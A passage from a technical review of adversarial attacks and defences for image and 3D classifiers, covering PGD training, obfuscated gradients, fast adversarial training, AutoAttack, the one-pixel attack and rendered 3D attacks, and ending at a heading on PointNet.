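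They used PGD for the inner problem. Under an ℓ∞ limit, PGD is essentially the basic iterative method started from a random point within that limit. The random start lets a tester run the attack many times on one image and keep the best result.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the loss has many peaks. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. The evidence is good but indirect, since any number of random starts could miss a rare higher peak.

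On CIFAR-10, they trained a widened ResNet with seven PGD steps per image and ε = 8. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On PGD examples transferred from an independently trained copy, its accuracy was 64.2%. PGD therefore did more damage when computed on the network itself, whereas on the ImageNet network a transferred one-step attack had done more. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

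Adversarial training depended heavily on network size. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images. A decision boundary has to be more complicated to keep every permitted variation of an image on the correct side than to separate the original images alone. The need for larger networks may partly explain why Kurakin and colleagues had no success training with iterative examples on ImageNet, a much harder dataset.

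### Defences that hid their gradients

Iterative attacks had become the usual test by 2018, and new defences appeared to pass it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on preventing an attacker from using the model's gradients directly. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the attack limits stated in each defence's paper.

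Some of the defences processed the image with a function that has no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before classification. Most small changes, such as from 0.50 to 0.51, then have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Because the rounded image is still close to the original, an attacker can apply the rounding as usual but compute the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough for an attack over many steps.

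Other defences randomly changed the image or the network each time, so a single gradient was mostly noise. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. Some defences first ran a long optimisation on the image, which made gradients passing back through it explode or vanish. For these, Athalye and colleagues rewrote the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the optimisation.

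They also listed symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

The ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues had shown the last of these symptoms in 2016, when its accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8. The absence of such symptoms does not prove that a defence works. Its defender has to argue that no attack can succeed, and a tester can refute that by finding one that does.

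PGD training withstood the attacks by Athalye and colleagues. They could reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network only to 47%, which was consistent with the original claims.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The drawback of PGD training is its cost. Seven attack steps per image mean seven extra passes through the network for every update of the weights. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to FGSM and started it from a random point within the budget. They also borrowed techniques from speed competitions, such as lower-precision arithmetic. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, all with the faster training procedure:

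| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start was as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker test. In Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD training with the same speed-ups scores 4.6 points higher, though it takes over five times as long.

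They called the failures in the table "catastrophic overfitting". The network gains some robustness at first, then loses all of it within a single pass through the training data. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded one such collapse at around the 23rd pass. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone watching only the FGSM figure would have thought that training had suddenly succeeded. FGSM accuracy had been misleading in the same way in 2016, on a larger dataset.

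Wong and colleagues had suggested that the random start helps by giving the network more varied examples, since plain FGSM always moves every pixel value by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed this explanation. They trained with PGD but forced every change to be +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% with normal PGD, so the lack of variety did not reduce robust accuracy.

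They argued that the random start works by making perturbations shorter. If the attacker starts at a random point, takes a step of α and clips the result to the budget, the mean square change per pixel value is

−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3

With α = 1.25ε this comes to 0.79ε², or a typical change of 0.89ε, which is about 7/255 when ε = 8/255. The loss is closer to a straight line over shorter distances, so a single gradient is more reliable there. If this argument is right, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as FGSM with a random start. It did about as well, at 45.35% against 45.60%, when training was stopped before any collapse.

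A shorter step only postpones the problem. The random start extended the range in which FGSM training worked from ε = 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. In the longer training runs of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start also delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that the random start matters because it lets the network recover after its robustness collapses. As evidence, it reports a run of plain FGSM training that switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse. The network collapsed several times but still ended up robust. This is broadly compatible with the shorter-step explanation, which concerns how often the gradient goes wrong rather than what happens afterwards.

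Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. This discourages the bending that Tramèr and colleagues had found. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at large ε, with results close to those of ten-step PGD training.

### AutoAttack

PGD can mislead a tester too. A poorly chosen step size makes a model look robust. PGD also usually maximises cross-entropy, whose gradient depends on the scale of the class scores. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addressed both problems.

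Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, so the tester chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image so far.

The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio, divides one gap between scores by another:

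DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. The toy cat from the earlier sections has scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, so its DLR is −0.5/2 = −0.25. Multiplying all the scores by 100, much as defensive distillation did, almost eliminates the cross-entropy gradient but leaves the DLR unchanged.

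AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients and may query the model 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 models from recent papers, excluding defences with a random component. Accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. PGD-trained networks lost little accuracy. The one from Mądry and colleagues ended at 44.04%, and the fast FGSM network from Wong and colleagues fell from 46.06% to 43.21%.

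Some results show why a tester needs several attacks. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% with the DLR loss. Another had more than 30% under both versions of Auto-PGD but only 20.44% under Square Attack, a gap that is a symptom of gradient masking.

AutoAttack became the usual test of robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. However, a defender can tune a model to pass a fixed test. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum. *RobustBench* (2020) set up a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack and also invites attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack flags a result as suspicious. The site ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any of these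 attacks.

Defences that use randomness still need particular care in testing. When Croce and Hein attacked such defences, they averaged 20 gradients at each step. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added random noise inside a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. Under Auto-PGD at ε = 0.166, the network was 55% accurate with noise shaped to match the effects of attacks, 24% with plain noise and 0% with no noise. The shaped noise had a much smaller advantage under Square Attack. This is consistent with part of its benefit coming from disturbing the gradient, which Square Attack doesn't use, but it might also be because Square Attack is weaker.

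### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 has images like those of CIFAR-10, sorted into 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
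| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

This is an improvement on early 2020, when the best CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255 reached 59.53% and the one ImageNet model they tested at 4/255 reached 27.6%. But the attacks still succeed on about a fifth of the images that the best models classify correctly, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

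The last column overstates how much clean accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often have different designs and more training data. Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. In these comparisons, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The designs all matched on ImageNet, but many of the CIFAR comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

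The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, so more recent defences may do better than those in the table. The leaderboard also covers only classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and its figures do not apply to models that take images together with text. They also do not apply to other kinds of perturbation. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection under other measures of perturbation size. None of the budgets in the table allows an attacker to change one pixel by any amount.

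## The one-pixel attack (2017–2026)

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) introduced the one-pixel attack in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks*. It makes a classifier mislabel an image by changing a single pixel to any colour. It needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each class but not the model's gradients or parameters, so it is a black-box attack. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) wrongly puts it among the white-box attacks, while Akhtar and Mian (2018), in their survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, list it as black-box. Its success rate was roughly 64–73% on a noisy version of CIFAR-10 but only 23–35% on the ordinary test set.

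### The search problem

For a target class t, the attacker solves:

maximise fₜ(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ 1

Here fₜ is the probability that the model gives to class t. In an untargeted attack, the attacker can instead minimise the probability of the correct class. The attacker may change the pixel's colour by any amount.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 256³ colours, which gives about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. At 10,000 images per second, trying them all would take about 20 days for a single image. Gradients would shorten the search, as they do in JSMA, but a black-box attacker does not have them. Even for a white-box attacker, the gradient at the original colour would be a poor guide to the effect of a large change, such as from black to white.

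Su and colleagues describe the attack as searching thin slices of the space of images. It can change only three of an image's 3,072 dimensions (the red, green and blue values of one pixel), but by as much as the colour scale allows. FGSM can change all 3,072, but only slightly. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already changed classifiers' labels by altering single pixels, though only as the starting point for a local search that altered about 30. Later researchers applied the same limit to 3D data with the one-point attack.

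### Differential evolution

Differential evolution is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves them by combining them. In the one-pixel attack, each candidate contains a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 candidates, with coordinates spread evenly over the image and colour values drawn from a normal distribution centred on 128.

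In each generation, every candidate gets one child. The algorithm picks three candidates at random, r1, r2 and r3, and computes:

child = r1 + F · (r2 − r3), with F = 0.5

Suppose the three candidates are these:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 10 | 12 | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| r2 | 20 | 8 | 250 | 30 | 100 |
| r3 | 14 | 10 | 190 | 50 | 80 |
| Child | 13 | 11 | 230 | 30 | 70 |

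The child's column is 10 + 0.5 · (20 − 14) = 13, and the attacker computes the other four numbers the same way. The attacker then applies the child's change to the image and submits it to the model. If the child lowers the probability of "cat" further than the parent did, for example to 0.55 rather than 0.62, it replaces the parent. Otherwise the parent stays.

Su and colleagues print a plus sign between r2 and r3, where the standard rule has a minus. This is almost certainly a misprint, because with a plus, the child's column would be 27, and children's coordinates would on average be twice those of the population, so many would fall outside the image. The minus sign also makes the step size adjust automatically. While the candidates are far apart, their differences are large and the children land far away. As the candidates gather around a few promising pixels, the differences shrink and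 the search becomes finer.

Each child competes only with its own parent, so a very good candidate cannot quickly replace the rest of the population, and the search can continue in several parts of the image at once. With 400 children per generation and up to 100 generations, the attack tests at most about 40,000 changes, or one in 430,000 of the possibilities. On the three CIFAR-10 networks that Su and colleagues attacked, successful attacks took an average of between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations. The probability of the correct class sometimes fell smoothly over the generations and sometimes dropped suddenly when the search found a much better pixel.

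The one-pixel attack omits crossover, a step in many versions of differential evolution that copies some of the parent's numbers into the child. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, tested crossover in a five-pixel attack and found no benefit. Across nine settings, the success rate stayed between 70.9% and 72.3%. They suggested that a pixel's position and colour only work in combination, so a child gains nothing from inheriting one without the other.

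### Success rates and test images

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10: the All Convolutional Network, Network in Network and VGG16. They used two sets of test images, the original CIFAR-10 test set and a version from the machine learning competition site Kaggle that contains noisy and distorted images.

| Attack and images | All Convolutional Network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
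|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, Kaggle | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Untargeted, original | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Targeted, Kaggle | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Targeted, original | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |
| Untargeted random search, Kaggle | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |

The two sets of images differed in how they were selected as well as in noise. On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only images that the network classified correctly. On the Kaggle set, they attacked all images and treated the network's answer as the correct label, even when it was wrong. Images that a network gets wrong probably tend to lie near a boundary between classes, which makes them easier to attack.

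However, this cannot explain most of the gap. The All Convolutional Network was 86.94% accurate, so it misclassified about 13% of the images. Even if the attack had succeeded on all of those, leaving them out would only reduce its success rate from 68.71% to about 64%. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on cleaner images. They also made small changes to two of the networks between the experiments, which may have had an effect. VGG16 was the hardest network to fool on the Kaggle images but not on the original ones, so the results do not establish which design is most robust.

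The targeted success rates are much lower because each attack must produce one chosen class. On the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks per image, one for each wrong class, and counted the untargeted attack as successful if any of them worked. On average, the attacks could move a Kaggle image into about two other classes. For the original images, the average was between a third and just over half of a class.

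Some pairs of classes were much easier to confuse than others. The attack often made the classifier label cats as dogs but hardly ever as automobiles. Most pairs were about equally vulnerable in both directions, although on the original images it was far easier to make ships pass as airplanes than the reverse. One Kaggle picture of a dog could be misclassified as any of the nine other classes, each through a different change to one pixel.

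A comparison with random search shows how much of the attack's success is due to differential evolution. On VGG16, differential evolution succeeded four times as often as trying random pixels and colours, but on the All Convolutional Network, random search alone fooled the network on half the images. The paper gives the length of the random search as 100 attempts per image in one place and 80,000 evaluations in another. If the lower number is right, harmful pixels must be very common in some images.

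Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet on 150 ImageNet images, resized to 227 × 227 pixels, and succeeded 16.04% of the time. There were about 50 times more possible changes than for CIFAR-10, but they kept the same settings, so a longer search might have done better. AlexNet was only 57.26% accurate before the attack. The network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 22.91%, which Su and colleagues interpret as nearly uniform uncertainty over all the classes. That seems wrong, because a uniform distribution over 1,000 classes would give each one 0.1%.

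The attack succeeds considerably more often when it can change more pixels. On the Kaggle images, changing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate on the All Convolutional Network from 68.71% to 86.53%. Changing five pixels gave 86.34%, apparently on Network in Network, although the paper's text and table caption name different networks.

FGSM, which changes all 1,024 pixels, succeeded on 93.67% of images against Network in Network and 90.93% against VGG16. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's local search reached about 98% on both by changing 30 to 33 pixels. Su and colleagues conclude from this comparison that one pixel is enough for most natural images, but the one-pixel success rates in the same table are 35.20% and 31.40%. The FGSM figures are the same in an early version of their paper, so they do not seem to have rerun that attack on the final networks.

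### Where the figure of 70.97% comes from

Many readers know a different success rate for the attack, 70.97%. Akhtar and Mian report that it fooled three networks on that share of the tested images, with an average confidence of 97.47%, and *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (2020) repeats both figures. They come from the abstract of the paper's early version, from 2017, where 70.97% is the average of the untargeted success rates on the three networks (73.80%, 73.04% and 66.08%).

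The early version describes its images only as coming from the CIFAR-10 test dataset. Its rates are close to the later results for the Kaggle images and far above those for the original test set. Average confidence in the wrong answers also fell in the final version, to 65–79% on the Kaggle images and 54–60% on the original test set.

Quoting the final version may not avoid the problem. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* gives 63.5% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 without mentioning that this is the Kaggle result. The rate for correctly classified images from the original test set is half that.

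### Do small changes have to add up?

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of why networks are so sensitive depends on the accumulation of many tiny changes. Su and colleagues argued that this accumulation might not be necessary to explain the sensitivity, since they had changed only one pixel.

They are right about the images on which their attack works. FGSM with ε = 8 changes the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by a total of 24,576 grey levels. The one-pixel attack on Network in Network changed each of a pixel's three colour values by 133 on average, or about 400 grey levels in total. In a linear model with weights of similar size, this would have about one sixtieth of FGSM's effect. The attack therefore works only if it finds a pixel with unusual influence, an image close to a boundary, or a strongly nonlinear response.

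But a change of 133 levels out of 255 is not small. On the 0–1 scale its Euclidean length is at least 0.9, while Carlini and Wagner needed 0.17 on average to fool their CIFAR-10 network. The linear account is about changes too faint to see, so the one-pixel attack does not test it. FGSM's much higher success rate also suggests that small changes adding up across many pixels matter for many images where changing one pixel is not enough.

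The attack does not show that networks are nonlinear either. The toy classifier from the earlier sections is linear, yet darkening the first pixel of its input by slightly more than 0.25 changes the label from "cat" to "dog". Its input has only two pixels, so each one strongly affects the result. Real networks take many more pixels, so it is surprising that one can still have such a large effect.

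### How one pixel affects the whole network

Two of the attack's inventors looked for an explanation inside the network. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, compared the activations for an image before and after the change. A convolutional network applies many small filters across the image, and each produces a grid of outputs called a feature map. For every position in a layer, Vargas and Su took the largest difference across all the filters:

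PM = max over k of (FMₖ − FMₖ^adv)

FMₖ is the feature map of filter k for the original image, and FMₖ^adv is the filter's map for the altered image. They called the result a propagation map.

In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the effect of a successful attack began at one spot and spread as it passed through the layers. In one example, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's feature map, and some activations changed by nearly as much as the largest original activation. Changes can therefore accumulate inside the network even when only one input pixel changes, which further weakens the argument against accumulation.

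The spread alone does not decide whether an attack succeeds. Vargas and Su compared 318 successful attacks with 682 failures and found that the average spread was very similar in every layer. In one failed attack, the influence spread at least as strongly as in the successful example, and the network's confidence in the correct class fell from 99% to 52%. In another, it also spread strongly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. The clearest difference was that successful attacks tended to be closer to the centre of the image.

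They then took each successful attack and applied the same colour change to a different pixel, either one of the eight neighbours or one chosen at random. The first row gives the attack's success rate on correctly classified images. The other two rows give the share of those successful attacks that still worked after the move.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original one-pixel attack | 59% | 33% |
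| Same change, neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change, random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

Vargas and Su concluded that the weak spots are receptive fields, the small regions of the image that individual units in the network respond to, rather than single pixels. The large difference in success between neighbouring and random pixels supports this. Because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, the same change should set off a similar response in the first layer wherever it is made, so its location must determine what the later layers do with it. Still, moving the change by one pixel undid about two thirds of the attacks. Most would therefore fail if the attacker could not control the exact position, for example because a camera takes the picture.

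### Faster and stronger sparse attacks

Testing thousands of images to find one pixel is slow, and much of the later work has tried to speed it up. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that differential evolution was the most common method. They also describe faster methods. OPPSLA searches for a short program that generates the attacks, and needs about a third as many queries. RISOPA combines evolution with gradient information and runs up to 57 times as fast with a similar success rate, but it needs partial access to the model, so it isn't purely black-box. Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by their reported success rates, because the studies used different images and networks.

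Other researchers made the attack less visible by allowing more pixels. In their five-pixel attack, Su and colleagues had the search minimise:

0.25 · P + 0.75 · C

P is the probability of the correct class, and C is the average colour change divided by 256. On the All Convolutional Network, this attack succeeded on 71.86% of images while changing each colour value of the five pixels by about 20 grey levels on average, compared with 123 for the one-pixel attack on the same type of network. Reducing F from 0.9 to 0.1 lowered the average change from 25.7 to 20.3 grey levels, and the success rate fell by little more than one percentage point.

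The five-pixel attack succeeded against AlexNet on 31.87% of 250 ImageNet images, with an average change of 2.36 grey levels. This result needs caution because the images were a random sample, which must have included some that AlexNet already misclassified, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of only 14.88%.

Two later methods can change more than one pixel, but try to change as few as possible or to stay within a fixed number. Sparse-RS (sparse random search) is a black-box attack that needs no population of candidates. It starts from a random set of pixels, repeatedly swaps some of them for others with new colours, and keeps each swap that improves the attack.

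σ-zero uses gradients instead. The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the slightest change and then stays there. σ-zero replaces this count with a smooth formula, in which a change of size d counts as:

d² / (d² + σ)

If σ is 0.001, an unchanged value counts as 0 and a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996. Smaller changes count as values in between, which gives the attack a gradient to follow. The attack ranked first among ℓ0 attacks in the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, but they tested only gradient attacks, so the ranking does not show how it compares with Sparse-RS or an evolutionary search.

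### Defences and practical risk

A single strongly altered pixel is fairly easy to remove. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If eight values in a 3 × 3 block are close to 100 and an attacker sets the ninth to 255, the median stays close to 100. To control the median completely, the attacker would have to change five of the nine values. Su and colleagues acknowledged that existing detectors based on smoothing and on reducing the number of colours could catch such attacks, and they did not expect their attack to evade these detectors much better than other ℓ0 attacks. They objected that such steps take extra time, which matters for a self-driving car or a security camera, and may affect accuracy on ordinary images.

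Morshed and colleagues list several defences with high reported success. One, which removes noise only from selected patches of the image, stopped 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, though it can alter legitimate details. Another, which reconstructs the original image, restored 98.7% of the lost accuracy. A third detected every attack on a set of medical images but raised false alarms on image artefacts.

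These figures do not establish how well the defences would work against an attacker who knows about them. Differential evolution needs only the model's output, so an attacker can treat the filter and classifier as one model and search for a change that still fools the classifier after filtering. Hiding the gradient does not stop this search. A median filter is more likely to work because it limits the effect of any single pixel.

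Outside the laboratory, the one-pixel attack faces the same problems as the photographed images of Kurakin and colleagues, but its effect is concentrated in one spot. Morshed and colleagues conclude that sensor noise, compression and resizing can easily disrupt it, and that it matters more as a way to study networks than as a practical threat. They do cite one physical attack on traffic sign recognition, which succeeded 25% of the time at viewing angles of up to 45°.

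The risk is greater where an attacker can alter the file itself. One study in the review tested a classifier that detects dividing cells, a sign of cancer, in tissue images of 64 × 64 pixels. The study reported that changing one pixel made the classifier miss these cells in 91% of cases. Making it detect dividing cells in normal tissue was harder.

### The gap in tests on transformers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns convolutional networks and small images. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies published up to February 2026 and rated the data as highly diverse in only four. They judged 28 reproducible, but only two came with complete code.

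A vision transformer first cuts an image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a token. Morshed and colleagues suggest that this might dilute the effect of a single pixel among the others in its patch. None of the 32 studies they reviewed tested whether this helps vision transformers resist the attack, but elsewhere in the review they name vision transformers as one reason why natural images are less vulnerable to it.

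It is plausible, but far from certain, that the other pixels in a patch dilute the effect of changing one. The numbers in a token are usually weighted sums of the patch's pixel values. Adding more pixels to a sum does not reduce the contribution of any one of them, so a large change to a pixel with a large weight would still have a large effect. Running the same attack on both kinds of network would be needed to test whether transformers learn such weights and whether their later layers pass the effect on.

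## Why attacks moved to 3D data and what had to change (2017–2018)

Some classifiers take 3D data as input, such as the points that a laser scanner measures on an object's surface. Researchers began to attack 3D objects through pictures of them in 2017, and in 2018 they attacked models that work directly on 3D data. The gradient methods needed few changes, but researchers needed new ways to limit and measure perturbations.

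### Reasons to expect the same weakness

Gradient attacks can be applied to any input as long as the loss changes smoothly with each input number. The coordinates of a 3D point meet this condition just as pixel values do, and the gradient gives a direction in which to move the point.

Researchers often describe a 3D object by 1,024 points, each with an x, a y and a z coordinate. That makes 3,072 numbers, the same as in a CIFAR-10 image. If a model responds to these numbers in a roughly linear way, many tiny changes to them can add up to a large change in its output, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of FGSM.

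Attacks on 3D data were also a practical concern. Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, list self-driving cars, drones, robots and healthcare among the uses of 3D data. Many cars and robots scan their surroundings with depth cameras or lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

### Attacks through pictures of 3D objects

Kurakin and colleagues had photographed flat prints from roughly straight ahead. A solid object is harder to disguise because it looks different from every side. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by averaging over viewpoints. Their attack changes only the texture, the colour pattern on the object's surface, and solves:

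maximise E[ln P(y_t | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original texture, x′ the altered one and y_t the target class. The function t renders the object from a random angle and distance, in random light, and E is the average over these random choices. The first term rewards images that the classifier assigns to the target class. The second penalises visible colour differences d, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

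Suppose darkening one patch of the object raises the log-probability of the target by 0.4 when seen from the front but lowers it by 0.6 when seen from the side. The average effect is −0.1, so an attack that averages over both views lightens the patch, while an attack computed only from the front would darken it.

The attacker also needs the gradient with respect to the texture. When the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so this gradient is easy to compute. At each step, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 pictures, at least eight of which were new.

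They tested ten computer models of objects with 20 random target classes each. Inception-v3 assigned the target class to 83.4% of the pictures on average and the correct class to 1.1%, compared with 68.8% for the original textures. They then 3D-printed two objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each:

| Object and target | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
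| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other misclassifications were close to the target class, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. Two objects are too few to estimate a general success rate, but they show that a targeted attack can still work when an object is photographed from different angles.

Other researchers changed an object's shape or lighting. They used a differentiable renderer, a program that draws a picture of a scene and also computes how each pixel depends on the scene. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, traced the loss L back to the shape with the chain rule:

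∂L/∂V = ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂N · ∂N/∂V

V stands for the positions of points on the surface, N for the directions the surface faces, and I for the pixels. Moving a point tilts the surface around it, which changes the shading and therefore the loss. Small changes to the shape of a banana made ResNet-101 label it "slug" with 91% probability. Such shapes rarely worked from new angles. In attacks computed from five views, the altered shape fooled the classifier in only 3.6% of other views, while the altered lighting fooled it in 64.2%.

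*Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared attacks that change a scene's surface, light or material with ordinary pixel attacks, limiting how much any pixel in the final picture could change. Against AlexNet, untargeted attacks succeeded 100% of the time when they changed pixels directly, 89.3% when they changed the directions the surface faced, 29.6% when they changed the light and 18.9% when they changed the material. Changing the light alters many pixels at once, so the attacker cannot give each pixel the value that would help most. The surface directions gave the attacker two numbers to adjust per pixel, which may be why changing them worked almost as well as changing pixels directly.

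In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) reported nearly 100% success in making classifiers output a chosen wrong class by changing shapes alone. This is consistent with the lower rates of Zeng and colleagues because *MeshAdv* penalised uneven movement between neighbouring points on the surface but set no limit on pixel changes. Its main tests also kept the camera and lighting fixed.

All four attacks still fool a model that takes a flat picture as input. The renderer only determines which pictures the attacker can produce. Paint does not change an object's shape, so a model that receives only the coordinates of points on the surface would get the same input from the painted turtle as from an ordinary one. A change of shape would alter those coordinates, but none of the four studies attacked a model that uses them. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*,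 raised this objection to earlier work on physical objects and attacked such a model.

### Voxels, meshes and point clouds

There are three common ways to store a 3D shape:

- A mesh is a set of corner points, called vertices, joined into triangles that form the surface.
- A voxel grid divides space into small cubes and records which of them the object occupies. A grid of 30 × 30 × 30 has 27,000 cubes.
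- A point cloud is an unordered set of points, usually on the object's surface.

A model can also render the shape from several sides and pass the images to an image network. *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (2019) leaves out this approach because existing methods for testing image classifiers apply to it.

The usual benchmark is ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 classes, such as airplanes, chairs and bottles. Of these, 9,843 are for training and 2,468 for testing. The objects come as meshes, and researchers typically sample 1,024 points from each surface and scale the cloud to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. These clouds are more complete than most real scans, because a scanner in one place captures only the side of the object facing it.

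A voxel grid is the closest of the three to an image, since each cube has a fixed place and a value between 0 and 1. In *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers*, Su, Gadelha and colleagues (2018) could therefore use the clipped iterative steps of Kurakin and colleagues almost unchanged. They made 400 attempts per model, aiming at classes the model had scored lowest. The attack reached the target 370 times against VoxNet, a voxel network, and 399 times against an image network whose input was six simple pictures of the voxels. It also fooled a point-cloud network, so the expectation that 3D models would fail was correct.

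The attack on VoxNet needed to change a cube's value by up to 0.061 on average. Rounding would remove such a change in a grid that records only whether each cube is full or empty, so the result is less alarming than it looks.

### PointNet and its critical points

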